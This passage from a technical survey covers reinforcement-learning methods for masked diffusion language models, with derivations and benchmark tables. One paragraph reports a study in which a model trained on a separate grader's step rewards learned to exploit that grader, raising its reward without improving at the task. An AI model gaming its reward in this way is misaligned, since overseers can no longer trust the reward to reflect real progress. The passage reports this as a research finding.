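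The savings in computation are easier to attribute. Training was extremely slow with a new batch for every update, but DMPO remained stable with up to 24 updates per batch. A fast approximate decoder also made generation up to eight times faster. Together, these let DMPO match diffu-GRPO's Countdown reward with 31% of the computation.

### Whether negative weights bring the loophole back

Negative weights remove the guarantee that made the weighted ELBO safe. In the two-token example from the previous section, the ELBO of the wrong answer "4", "2" fell by 2.15 although the answer became slightly more probable. wd1 gives this answer a weight of −0.061, so if the ELBO is the likelihood estimate, the change lowers the loss by 0.13 and training favors it. With only positive weights, the answer would have a weight of 0.087 and the same change would raise the loss by 0.19.

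The wd1 experiments used the one-pass estimate, which has the same weakness. In the same example, the one-pass estimate falls by 2.81, more than the ELBO does.

Leaving out the importance ratio also removes the brake that clipping provides, so a fixed negative weight continues to act for as long as the batch is in use. Even with exact likelihoods, the group baseline changes the objective to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

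This loss has no minimum, because the model can lower it indefinitely by pushing the probability of any below-average answer towards zero. Training on a fixed batch therefore no longer converges to the tilted distribution. Zhu and colleagues show that subtracting the exact ratio of the current model's probability to the sampling model's would leave the gradient of the forward divergence unchanged. The group baseline approximates this ratio as 1, which is accurate only while the two models are close. The argument also requires exact likelihoods, so it holds only approximately with the ELBO.

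In practice, small learning rates, gradient clipping and new batches limit the damage. The ablations show that negative weights help far more than they hurt on these tasks, so lowering the estimates must usually have made wrong answers less probable. But DMPO became slightly unstable late in training with more than 24 updates per batch, and Tang and colleagues warn in *GDSD* that explicit penalties on bad answers can destabilise training. Both are consistent with the loophole, but overfitting to an old batch would look similar. A direct test would have to track the variational gap of wrong answers on a model small enough that every order can be enumerated.

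### Giving hints when every answer is wrong

Negative weights can't help when all the answers in a group are equally wrong, because the net weights are zero. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (IGPO; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) inserts pieces of a known solution into the blank answer and uses the diffusion model's ability to fill gaps to write the rest.

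IGPO does this only if every answer in a group is wrong. It cuts the worked solution $y$ into chunks, leaving out the final result so that the model can't simply copy it. For each new attempt, it picks a random share of the chunks, between 20 and 60% in the main comparison, and places them where they occur in the solution:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if position } i \text{ belongs to a chosen chunk},\\ \text{mask} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

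The decoder fills the masks without changing the hints. If $C$ of the new answers are right, IGPO replaces $\min(C, \lfloor\lambda G\rfloor)$ wrong answers with right ones, where $\lambda$ limits the share of the group it replaces. The group then contains both right and wrong answers, so its advantages are no longer zero. Training continues with GRPO and a one-pass likelihood estimate, but the same hints could also supply right answers to a weighted-likelihood method.

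The hinted answers don't come from the model's own distribution, and the importance ratio doesn't correct for the hints, so IGPO combines reward training with learning from examples. To keep the inserted text from changing the model too much, IGPO trains on only the 20% of hint tokens where the model's prediction is most uncertain. Using all hint tokens made training less stable.

IGPO reduced the number of all-wrong groups by about 60%. The table compares IGPO with diffu-GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on solutions that another model had shortened. AMC is a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, and its scores are averages over 16 attempts.

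| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before training | 81.5 | 39.0 | 14.5 |
| diffu-GRPO | 81.9 | 40.2 | 17.5 |
| IGPO | 83.6 | 42.8 | 18.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6 | 45.2 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IGPO | 86.4 | 47.4 | 24.4 |

The hints helped on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.6 points over diffu-GRPO on AMC, the hardest of them. Fine-tuning on the shortened solutions accounts for 5.4 points of the full recipe's average 7.7-point gain. Both stages require worked solutions, so IGPO does not help with problems that have only a verifier.

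Inserting parts of the solution worked better than inserting all of it, and both beat training without hints. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the parts the model writes itself stay closer to what it would normally produce. They also measured how often at least one of five answers to a GSM8K problem was right. This rate fell during standard reward training but stayed stable with IGPO.

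## Scoring the steps the model actually took

The methods covered so far estimate the probability of a finished answer, which is a sum over every sequence of denoising steps that could produce it. Trainers who generate the answer themselves can record the steps the decoder took. If we treat each partly masked text as a state and each denoising step as an action, we can compute the policy gradient from the probability of that recorded trajectory alone.

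### Why one trajectory is enough

For a trajectory $z$ that fills the sets of positions $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ and ends in the answer $x$,

$$p_\theta(z) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(\sigma_k \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}}) \prod_{i\in\sigma_k} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}}).$$

This is a single term of the enormous sum for the sequence likelihood. The reward depends only on the finished answer, so averaging it over answers or over trajectories gives the same number, $J(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,r(x)$. Differentiating as before gives

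$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,r(x)\sum_k\Big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\sigma_k \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}}) + \sum_{i\in\sigma_k}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\sigma_{<k}})\Big)\Big].$$

Sampling trajectories avoids summing over all of them. In the earlier example, the two-token answer "4", "2" has a probability of 0.4 if the decoder writes the "4" first and 0.1 if it writes the "2" first. If the order is random, 80% of the rollouts that produce this answer take the first route. The average update therefore weights the routes as the gradient of the true log-likelihood does, which removes the loophole in the ELBO. Making the second route ever less probable brings no further benefit, because the decoder then rarely takes it and the update rarely includes it.

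The importance ratio for a recorded trajectory is also computable, as a product of one ratio per step.

SEPO (score entropy policy optimisation), by Oussama Zekri and Nicolas Boullé, was an early policy gradient method for discrete diffusion. It applies to models that estimate the ratio between the probabilities of two texts that differ in one token, and it works with rewards that are not differentiable.

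### When the choice of positions matters

The gradient has one term for the choice of tokens and one for the choice of positions. The position term is zero if the decoder picks positions at random or from left to right, because the choice then doesn't depend on the weights. Confidence-based decoders pick positions using the denoiser's predictions, so an update to the weights can change the order in which positions are filled.

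*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves with a two-position example that leaving out the position term can miss a way to improve the reward. The tokens are "a" and "b", and the reward is 1 if the first position holds "a". Suppose the decoder writes "a" there with probability 0.9 if it fills that position first, but only 0.5 if it fills it second. It chooses which position to fill first with probability proportional to $e^{c/0.5}$, where $c$ is the probability of the most likely token at that position. If $c$ is 0.9 for both positions, the decoder is equally likely to start with either, and the expected reward is 0.70. Lowering $c$ to 0.5 in the second position makes the decoder start with the first position 69% of the time, raising the expected reward to 0.78.

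The token term can't produce this improvement because either token in the second position leads to the same expected reward. The updates that raise "a" there and those that raise "b" therefore cancel out.

Many methods still treat the recorded positions as fixed. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*. They argue that raising a token's probability also raises the confidence at its position, so the decoder is more likely to choose that position. In the example above, this indirect effect averages to zero.

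How much the omission matters depends on how the decoder chooses positions. If it always fills the position whose most likely token has the highest probability, the choice is deterministic, and a small change in the weights doesn't change it unless two positions are tied. Away from ties, the token term alone therefore gives the exact gradient. But the expected reward jumps when two positions swap ranks, and the gradient doesn't capture that jump.

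LLaDA's decoder works differently during rollouts. It first samples a candidate token for every masked position and then keeps the candidate with the highest probability, so the choice of position is random too. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FEROM*, calculate its probability exactly. Given that position $i$ has drawn the token $x_i$, the decoder keeps it with probability

$$r_\theta(i) = \prod_{j\neq i}\Pr\big(\text{the candidate at } j \text{ is less probable than } x_i\big),$$

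apart from ties. For example, suppose that in a blank answer "4" has probability 0.5 in the first position, and that the second position offers "7" with probability 0.6 and two other tokens with 0.2 each. A drawn "4" survives unless the second position draws "7", so $r_\theta$ is 0.4 and the decoder writes "4" first with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If training raises "7" to 0.7, that falls to 0.15, even though the probability of "4" itself has not changed. With this decoder, the exact gradient has to include the position term.

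### Exact likelihoods for a fixed rule

DUEL, which Turok and colleagues use to evaluate models, computes the exact log-likelihood of a text when a deterministic rule chooses which positions to reveal. It does this by replaying generation. At each step it runs the denoiser, uses the rule to choose positions, adds up the log-probabilities of the text's own tokens there, and reveals them. The rule can go left to right, or it can choose the position with the highest top-token probability, the position with the largest margin between the two most likely tokens, or every position above a confidence threshold. When LLaDA answers multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable option, using exact likelihoods instead of the ELBO raises its accuracy on all six tasks that Turok and colleagues tried, by up to 9.7 points.

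For fresh rollouts under such a rule, DUEL adds nothing to the trajectory gradient, since the recorded steps already contain the same log-probabilities. It is more useful for text that the current model didn't write, such as the preferred and rejected answers in preference data, or answers from an older batch. An update may change the confidence ranking, in which case the new model would write the same answer in a different order. The recorded trajectory then has probability zero, although the answer itself may still be quite likely. Replaying the answer with the new model gives its actual probability, while a ratio computed with the old positions held fixed does not.

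Computing likelihoods with DUEL is still compute-intensive, since each one requires a full replay. DUEL also can't handle LLaDA's way of choosing among sampled candidates, because several trajectories can then lead to the same answer. Each likelihood is specific to one decoding rule, so it changes with the decoder's block size or the number of tokens per step.

### Paying for fewer steps

The full gradient requires a separate pass for every step. For an answer with 256 positions generated in 128 steps, each update takes 128 passes. Including the gradient computation, one update takes about three times as much computation as generating the answer. The estimate in diffu-GRPO needs only one pass per answer in each update.

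AGRPO, a variant of GRPO, estimates the objective from a random sample of the steps. If a method draws $K$ of $T$ steps uniformly and multiplies the sum of their terms by $T/K$, the estimate is correct on average. With 8 of 128 steps, each sampled step is weighted by 16, which makes the update noisy. AGRPO's reported scores are disputed (see the later section).

Another approach merges steps. Raajesh and colleagues describe StepMerge, from a method called d2. StepMerge cuts the trajectory into $N$ segments and scores all tokens revealed within a segment as if the decoder had revealed them together at the start. With 128 steps and 32 segments, each pass covers four steps and about eight tokens. TraceRL, which trains on the decoder's own traces, also merges neighbouring steps. According to Su and colleagues, it adds a value model, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer.

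Merging brings back some of the mean-field error, since the tokens in a segment no longer depend on one another. Raajesh and colleagues bound the divergence between the exact and merged trajectory distributions, but the bound includes the term $n\log(T/N + 1)$. For 256 tokens and four steps per segment, this term alone is 412, too large for the bound to be useful. Their experiments are more informative. With 32 segments, GSM8K accuracy at 128 positions was 78.0% when they sampled one segment per update, 81.0% when they sampled 12, and 81.3% when they sampled 16. Cutting the trajectory into 64 segments and sampling 16 gave 80.2%, so a more exact segmentation didn't help when the number of sampled segments stayed the same.

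Kunde and colleagues keep individual steps but choose them by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the denoiser is about the tokens it reveals. They prove that the error from leaving out steps is at most

$$B\,\max_k|A_k|\sum_{k\notin S}H_k,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected steps, $H_k$ is the entropy at step $k$, $A_k$ is its advantage and $B$ limits how fast the denoiser's outputs change with its weights. Selecting the steps with the highest entropy minimises this bound, though not necessarily the error itself. Their method, entropy-guided stepwise policy optimisation (EGSPO), gets the entropies from the rollout without extra passes. The selected steps are spread over the whole of generation, with a slight concentration in the middle, when part of the structure is in place but several continuations remain plausible.

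This selection is biased because confident steps never contribute, whereas random sampling with rescaling is unbiased. The model still learned faster and reached higher rewards than it did with evenly spaced or random steps, for the same amount of computation. The best number of steps depends on the time available. In 48 hours on eight H200 processors, Kunde and colleagues could make about 4,400 updates with 4 steps each, 3,600 with 8, or 2,400 with 16. GSM8K accuracy at 256 positions was 83.4% with 4 steps, 86.0% with 8, and 83.4% with 16.

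### Training the order as well as the tokens

Training the unmasking order requires a decoder that picks positions at random with known probabilities. LLaDOU, trained with a method called the diffusion chain of lateral thought (DCoLT), adds a module to LLaDA that scores the masked positions. The decoder draws positions one at a time without replacement, in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. This is a Plackett–Luce distribution, in which the probability of a sampled order is a simple product, so both the module and the denoiser can learn from the final reward.

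Mask-aware policy gradients (MAPG), the method of Raajesh and colleagues, does not use the module. It scores each position by the denoiser's own confidence, divided by a temperature that controls how random the choice is. If the scores are the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and the temperature is 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 have weights of 0.81 and 0.36, so the decoder keeps the more confident one first 69% of the time. The same forward passes yield both the token and the position terms. In the experiments, the score is instead the network's largest raw output at each position.

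The cleanest test compares MAPG with the same StepMerge training without the position term. The figures are percentages with 256 positions.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before training | 77.2 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| Tokens only | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
| Tokens and positions | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

The position term adds between 2.6 and 3.2 points. The lead on GSM8K grows to 4.4 points when the decoder can choose among all 256 positions instead of blocks of 32, as expected if the model had learned a better order. MAPG's accuracy on GSM8K varied by at most 0.2 points across three random seeds, so the lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. MAPG leads SPG by less than a point on Sudoku and Countdown at this length, although order might be expected to matter most on those tasks.

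When Raajesh and colleagues ran DCoLT themselves, it reached 84.3% on GSM8K when it scored every step and 80.1% with StepMerge. Both runs took about 800 GPU-hours, compared with 160 for MAPG, because DCoLT has to train its position module from scratch. LLaDOU's developers reported 88.1%, so the reruns probably don't show DCoLT's best performance.

#### Averaging over orders

FEROM uses the fact that the reward doesn't depend on the decoding order. Two rollouts can produce the same answer in different orders, and the trajectory gradient then makes different updates for the same text and reward. Su and colleagues average the update over all the orders that could have produced the answer, weighted by their probabilities. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can only lower its variance. For the answer "4", "2", every rollout would contribute 80% of the update for one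 order and 20% of the update for the other, whichever order the decoder took. If a deterministic rule sets the order, only one order is possible, so averaging changes nothing.

The exact average is as intractable as the likelihood, so FEROM approximates it with a fixed number of forward passes. Starting from a blank text, it retraces the finished answer. Each pass scores several of the answer's tokens at once and then reveals them. If two next positions are both plausible, the search can split into branches. For example, a position with a 70% chance of coming next starts a branch with weight 0.7, and the alternatives share a branch with weight 0.3. The objective multiplies the token log-probabilities by these weights.

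With 256 positions and one token per step, FEROM scored 85.7% on GSM8K, compared with ESPO's published 82.3% under the same decoding settings. The corresponding scores were 43.9% and 39.0% on MATH500, 46.3% and 42.1% on HumanEval, and 44.0% and 44.6% on MBPP. In a separate test, Su and colleagues compared gradient estimates with a nearly exact gradient over the last 16 positions of a block. Estimates from random masks agreed poorly with that gradient at every budget. Using a single plausible unmasking order did much better, and branching improved on it only when the budget was large, which suggests that one order usually has most of the probability.

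FEROM omits the gradient of the position choice, although Su and colleagues' exact formula includes it. When they added it in a test with only two prompts per update, training collapsed early. MAPG, however, benefits from the corresponding term. The two experiments used different batch sizes, and they also differ in clipping and decoding. MAPG clips the position ratio separately from the token ratio, and its decoder samples positions from a smooth distribution. LLaDA's decoder ranks candidates instead, so a small change in one token's probability can greatly change the decoding order. Either the clipping or the decoder could explain the opposite results, but nobody has run both position terms under one decoder.

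#### Leaving the denoiser frozen

If the unmasking order matters that much, one could train only the order and leave the denoiser unchanged. This avoids the likelihood problem because the only random actions are choices of position. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trains such a policy with GRPO. The denoiser always writes its most likely token, so answers to the same prompt differ only because of the positions chosen. Every step of a rollout receives the final reward.

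*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) also lets the policy mask tokens again. Each time the denoiser runs, a network with about 0.3 million parameters adds a correction to the confidence of every position, filled or masked. The decoder then samples which positions will hold tokens and masks the rest. A word that clashes with its neighbour can therefore be masked again, and the denoiser can predict that position again with the neighbour visible.

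This matters most when the decoder fills many positions at once. In an ablation with eight denoiser calls for 256 positions, an average of 32 new tokens per call, ReMaRL solved 50.0% of GSM8K. It solved 38.3% when trained without remasking, and 45.1% when the denoiser's internal representations were removed from the policy's input. In Shibaev and colleagues' comparison of decoding policies, ReMaRL scored highest with 4 to 32 calls on mathematics and with 8 or 16 on code. With 128 calls or more, some untrained decoding rules did better on MATH500 and HumanEval. A better order can avoid many errors of parallel decoding, but it can't add to the denoiser's mathematical knowledge, because the denoiser is frozen during training.

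### Which steps deserve the credit

GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. If a Sudoku answer fails because of one digit written at step 20, the update also lowers the probability of every correct digit. Averaged over many rollouts the errors cancel, but they add noise. A stepwise advantage compares the final reward with what one could expect before the step:

$$A_k = r(x) - V(\text{state before step } k),$$

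where $V$ is the average reward of rollouts that continue from that state. Subtracting $V$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because $V$ doesn't depend on what the step does.

Estimating $V$ by generating many continuations would be expensive. TraceRL trains a network for it, and PACT, covered later, also learns a value for partial answers. Kunde and colleagues instead use a property of diffusion models. At every step, the denoiser predicts all the masked tokens, so filling each mask with its most likely token gives a complete draft at no extra cost. If $\hat r_k$ is the reward of that draft, their method EGSPO-SA weights step $k$ by

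$$r(x) + \lambda\big(r(x) - \hat r_k\big)$$

and then subtracts the group average for that step. With $\lambda = 1$, a final reward of 1 gives a weight of 1.25 before a step whose draft scored 0.75, and a weight of 1 once the draft is already perfect. A poor draft is a poor estimate of $V$, but this alone doesn't bias the full gradient. It can make the gradient noisier.

The table gives results for LLaDA with 256 positions, 128 steps and no solved examples in the prompt.

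| | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| EGSPO, same reward for all steps | 93.6 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 37.8 |
| EGSPO-SA, stepwise advantages | 94.3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 40.4 |

Stepwise advantages account for little of the improvement. They add 3.6 points on Countdown, and 9.0 on the same task with Dream, but slightly lower the GSM8K score. Kunde and colleagues' plausible explanation is that a half-filled Sudoku grid already shows whether the solution is on track, while the draft of a half-written mathematical argument may end in a number that has little to do with the reasoning still to come.

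DiSPO, from Oba and colleagues, compares different completions of the same partly masked text. It picks one such text from each rollout, usually late in generation, and samples two ways to fill all the remaining masks from the stored predictions. It scores both completions and trains only on the newly filled tokens, so earlier tokens aren't penalized for what was filled in later. DiSPO adds this term to an existing method. The figures below are averages over three answer lengths.

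| | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO | 14.1 | 33.9 | 78.1 | 36.5 |
| diffu-GRPO with DiSPO | 31.4 | 53.9 | 79.9 | 37.8 |
| SPG | 26.2 | 67.2 | 79.9 | 37.4 |
| SPG with DiSPO | 43.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 38.5 |

DiSPO's term maximises the reward of filling all remaining masks in one step, which isn't how the decoder finishes an answer. The approximation is worst for nearly blank texts, where independently drawn tokens rarely fit together. In the Sudoku ablation, choosing mostly early states gave 19.4%, compared with 23.3% for mostly late ones. Only 17.8% of uniformly chosen states led to two completions with different rewards, and the rest provided no signal. The extra scoring slowed training to about 0.4 times its normal speed in Oba and colleagues' implementation, but DiSPO still overtook diffu-GRPO on Sudoku within the same training time.

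*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) tested using a separate model to grade intermediate steps, instead of computing rewards with the model being trained. The grader's rewards rose steadily during training but task performance didn't improve, so the language model had learned to exploit the grader. Training was also slower, at 7.6 seconds per iteration instead of 3.4.

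### The case for training from left to right

These methods are all meant to preserve the model's freedom to write in any order. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flexibility Trap* that this freedom is a handicap for mathematics and code. They first measure Pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Reward training can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces, so they take Pass@$k$ as a measure of how much training could improve the model.

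In a comparison on LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA 1.5, confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32 was often better than strict left-to-right decoding with a single attempt, but left-to-right decoding gained more from further attempts and usually overtook it. With 1,024 attempts per problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the HumanEval problems only with left-to-right decoding and 0.6% only with confidence-based decoding. Larger blocks, which give the decoder more freedom to choose the order, lowered Pass@k on HumanEval at 8, 32 and 128 attempts.

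Ni and colleagues trace this to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument can branch. A confidence-based decoder postpones these uncertain words and writes easier text further on. When it returns to the gap, the surrounding text leaves only one or two words that fit, so the decoder has in effect chosen a line of argument without sampling among the alternatives. The researchers measured much lower entropy at such words than in left-to-right decoding, while the average over all tokens was about the same.

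Their method, JustGRPO, generates its training answers from left to right, one token at a time, and applies ordinary GRPO. The probability of token $i$ comes from a text in which all earlier tokens are visible and everything from position $i$ on is masked:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{masks}).$$

The likelihood is exact and has no position term. Computing it is slow because the denoiser attends to both sides of a position, so each factor needs its own pass, and a full-length answer takes 256 passes. A faster version scores only the quarter of positions with the highest entropy.

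Because published results use different settings, Ni and colleagues retrained some earlier methods with all weights trainable, 256 positions and one token per step. ESPO's code scores come from its original paper, which used the same settings.

| | JustGRPO | SPG | ESPO | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| MATH500 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | – | 42.1 | – |
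| MBPP | 52.4 | – | 44.6 | – |

On GSM8K, JustGRPO matched ESPO's best accuracy in a similar training time and then kept improving. The tests used confidence-based decoding in blocks, so the model did well with a decoder it hadn't been trained on. The model could also still fill several positions at once. Its lead over the original LLaDA on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step. These results weaken the assumption behind most of the methods in this section, that training must match the decoder.

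#### How far the argument reaches

The Pass@k comparison tests only one kind of flexible decoder, which always fills in the easiest token first. A decoder that sometimes fills uncertain positions early might explore as widely as left-to-right decoding. Pass@1024 also allows far more attempts than training uses. A problem that the model solves once in 1,024 attempts yields a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. However, the HumanEval results also favor left-to-right decoding at just 8 attempts.

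The training results are harder to attribute. JustGRPO changes the order of the rollouts and makes the likelihood exact at the same time, so the gain could come from better exploration, a better gradient or both. Training on left-to-right rollouts with an ELBO estimate, or on confidence-based rollouts with exact likelihoods, would help separate these explanations.

Su and colleagues give the most direct reply with FEROM, which keeps the flexible order. With all weights trainable, it achieved results similar to JustGRPO's on mathematics and HumanEval with half as many scoring passes. LLaDOU, which learns its order, has a reported score of 59.1% on HumanEval, almost ten points above JustGRPO, but it uses an added module. Flexible orders therefore don't prevent good training, even if they make it more complicated.

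Kunde and colleagues object to training and testing with one token per step, because this doesn't train the model to predict several tokens jointly, which is the main attraction of diffusion. JustGRPO's results partly answer this objection, since the model improved at parallel decoding without being trained on it. Ni and colleagues limit their claim to general reasoning and acknowledge that earlier work found flexible orders better for Sudoku and logic puzzles. Their main experiments include neither Sudoku nor Countdown, the two tasks on which the choice of training method has made the largest difference.

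## Training the denoiser towards a reward-tilted target

JustGRPO and the other methods of the previous section avoid the sum over decoding orders by scoring one recorded route to the answer, often with dozens of forward passes. Training towards a reward-tilted distribution can avoid scoring routes altogether. The denoiser predicts tokens for one partly masked text at a time, and the reward-tilted distribution determines what each prediction should be. Training can therefore correct the predictions text by text, without computing the probability of a finished answer.

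### The target at a partly masked text

Write $p_0$ for the model before training and $p_a(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{a\,r(x)}$ for its tilted version, so that $a$ plays the role of $1/\beta$. Suppose a model already samples from $p_a$ and the next goal is a slightly stronger tilt, $a+h$. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, start from the fact that random masking ignores the reward. Once an answer is fixed, the chance of hiding any particular set of its tokens is the same under every tilt. The stronger tilt only changes how often each answer occurs, by a factor proportional to $e^{h\,r(x)}$. By Bayes' rule, the same factor reweights the answers that fit a given partly masked text:

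$$p_{a+h}(x_i = v \mid x_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[e^{h\,r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i = v] \,\big|\, x_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}_a\big[e^{h\,r(x)} \,\big|\, x_t\big]}.$$

Both averages are over the current model's completions of $x_t$. The numerator includes only those with token $v$ at position $i$.

Suppose only one position is still masked. Token A has probability 0.2 and leads to a reward of 1, and token B has probability 0.8 and leads to a reward of 0. A tilt of 1 multiplies A's weight by $e$, which gives 0.544, and leaves B's at 0.8. After rescaling, A has probability $0.544/1.344 \approx 0.405$. If other positions were still masked and only half of the completions with A were right, A's factor would be the average of $e$ and 1, and its probability would rise only to 0.317.

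### Discrete Tilt Matching

Estimating the two averages separately and dividing them would be very noisy. Discrete Tilt Matching (DTM) gets the same result by minimising a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a,\;t,\;x_t}\Big[e^{h\,r(x)}\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\Big].$$

This is the pre-training loss with each answer's contribution multiplied by $e^{h\,r(x)}$. In the example, a model that gives A probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.544\log q - 0.8\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.405$.

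Apart from the scaling of its weights, the loss is also the weighted ELBO with positive weights that an earlier section derived from the forward KL divergence. Chen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the model's distribution of answers is at most the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, divided by the average weight. Good predictions at every partly masked text therefore imply a good distribution of finished answers, provided that the decoder follows the random order that the loss assumes. DTM extends weighted likelihood with a schedule of small steps and a way to reduce noise.

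#### Small steps

With a strong tilt, a few answers carry almost all the weight. DTM therefore raises $a$ in steps of $h$. In each phase, a frozen copy of the model generates answers, and a new model trains on them with the loss, then replaces the frozen copy. Exact steps combine without error because their factors multiply. Two steps of 0.5 raise token A's probability from 0.2 to 0.292 and then to 0.405. In practice, each phase ends before the loss reaches its minimum, and the errors accumulate.

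The frozen copy also makes answers easy to reuse. DTM stores them in a buffer with their rewards and masks them anew for every update, so one rollout provides many different training texts.

#### The control variate

Even correct weights leave a lot of noise. At $h = 0$ every weight is 1 and the model should not change, but each sampled token still pushes its own probability up, and these pushes cancel only on average. DTM reduces the noise with a control variate, a term with a known average that offsets part of the random variation. If $w = e^{h\,r(x)}$ is the weight of an answer, the plain loss puts all of $w$ on the sampled token. The modified loss spreads part of it according to the frozen model's own prediction:

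$$w\,\mathbf{1}[v = x_i] \quad\longrightarrow\quad (w-c)\,\mathbf{1}[v = x_i] + c\,p_a(v \mid x_t).$$

The average target is unchanged, because a token drawn from $p_a$ equals $v$ with probability $p_a(v \mid x_t)$. In the one-position example with $h = 0.1$, the average push on A's raw network output at the start of the phase is 0.017 with both the plain loss and $c = 1$. The standard deviation of the push is 0.43 with the plain loss, 25 times the average, and 0.03 with $c = 1$. Chen and colleagues prove that $c = 1$ gives a lower variance than $c = 0$ whenever $h$ is small enough, and they use $c = 1$ for LLaDA.

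The control variate also works as a baseline. At the start of a phase, each answer's gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $w - c$. With $c = 1$, an answer with zero reward has no effect and one with a negative reward becomes less probable. DMPO's group baseline has a similar effect, but the resulting loss has no minimum. In DTM, the term with $p_a(v \mid x_t)$ keeps the minimum of the average loss at the tilted prediction.

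All this requires the frozen denoiser's predictions to match the actual frequency of tokens among the sampled answers. Confidence-based decoding and low sampling temperatures both break that condition. Chen and colleagues generated their Sudoku answers at temperature 0, one per puzzle, so the theorem is at best a guide for that task.

#### The maze study

To test the effects of the step size and the control variate, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8.9 million parameters to write paths through a fixed maze of 41 by 41 cells, given the start and the goal in the prompt. Before reward training, 31.3% of the sampled paths were valid, meaning they connected the two points without crossing a wall. The reward for a valid path grows with its smallest distance from the centre of the maze, and an invalid path scores −0.4.

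With $c = 1$ and $h = 2.5$, training gave more valid paths, higher rewards and better coverage of the maze. Removing the control variate, or raising $h$ to 7.5 with the same total computation, made most rollouts collapse onto a few nearly identical paths. Large steps may be risky because they make the weights much more uneven. A path with a reward of 0.5 has about 9 times the weight of an invalid one at $h = 2.5$, but about 850 times at $h = 7.5$, so a few samples can determine the whole update. An exact tilt would preserve the relative probabilities of paths with equal rewards at any step size, so at least part of this collapse must come from training on a finite sample.

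#### Results on LLaDA

For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues replaced the random masks with blockwise ones, as SPG does. The derivation still holds, because these masks don't depend on the reward either. The change raised Countdown accuracy from 67% to 81%. The table compares DTM with SPG, the strongest of their baselines, at two answer lengths. The Sudoku prompts include three solved examples.

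| | Before training, 256 / 512 | SPG, 256 / 512 | DTM, 256 / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7 / 26.2 | 94.0 / 93.1 | 99.2 / 99.4 |
| Countdown | 16.8 / 16.8 | 70.7 / 70.3 | 81.3 / 78.9 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 / 79.8 | 86.1 / 84.5 | 81.6 / 83.2 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 / 34.6 | 40.0 / 41.8 | 36.0 / 40.2 |

On Sudoku, DTM also reached a higher reward than SPG in less training time on the same eight processors.

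The wd1 experiments left open whether positive weights alone would work if they favoured good answers more strongly, and DTM's planning results provide some evidence. DTM's rewards for Sudoku and Countdown are never negative, so with $c = 1$ no answer starts a phase with a negative weight. A perfect Sudoku grid has a reward of 2, and at $h = 2.5$ its weight $w$ is 148 times that of a grid with no correct cell, compared with at most 2.7 times in wd1. Non-negative weights can evidently work on Sudoku, although the DTM and wd1 experiments also differ in their masks, prompts and sampling.

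DTM is weaker on mathematics. Chen and colleagues suspect that better predictions for individual partly masked texts don't produce a coherent long argument, and they note that DTM gains from longer answers. The step size could also matter. They used $h = 1$ for both mathematics sets and $h = 6$ for Countdown, where they found in an ablation that small steps moved the model too little in each phase.

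They also looked for lost variety on Countdown. On the rare problems that need multiplication or division, the original model scored 1.95%, DTM 2.78% and SPG 0%. The test set has only 256 problems, so DTM's gain over the original is at most two problems.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that likelihood-based reinforcement learning "may not be the ideal framework" for masked diffusion models. The Sudoku and Countdown results support that view, but SPG, which relies on likelihood bounds, is ahead on GSM8K and MATH500.

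### Distilling an advantage-guided teacher

Guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD) starts from the same tilted distribution but matches it differently. Write $p_\theta(x \mid x_t)$ for the product of the denoiser's probabilities for all the hidden tokens of answer $x$. Tang and colleagues define a "teacher" for each partly masked text:

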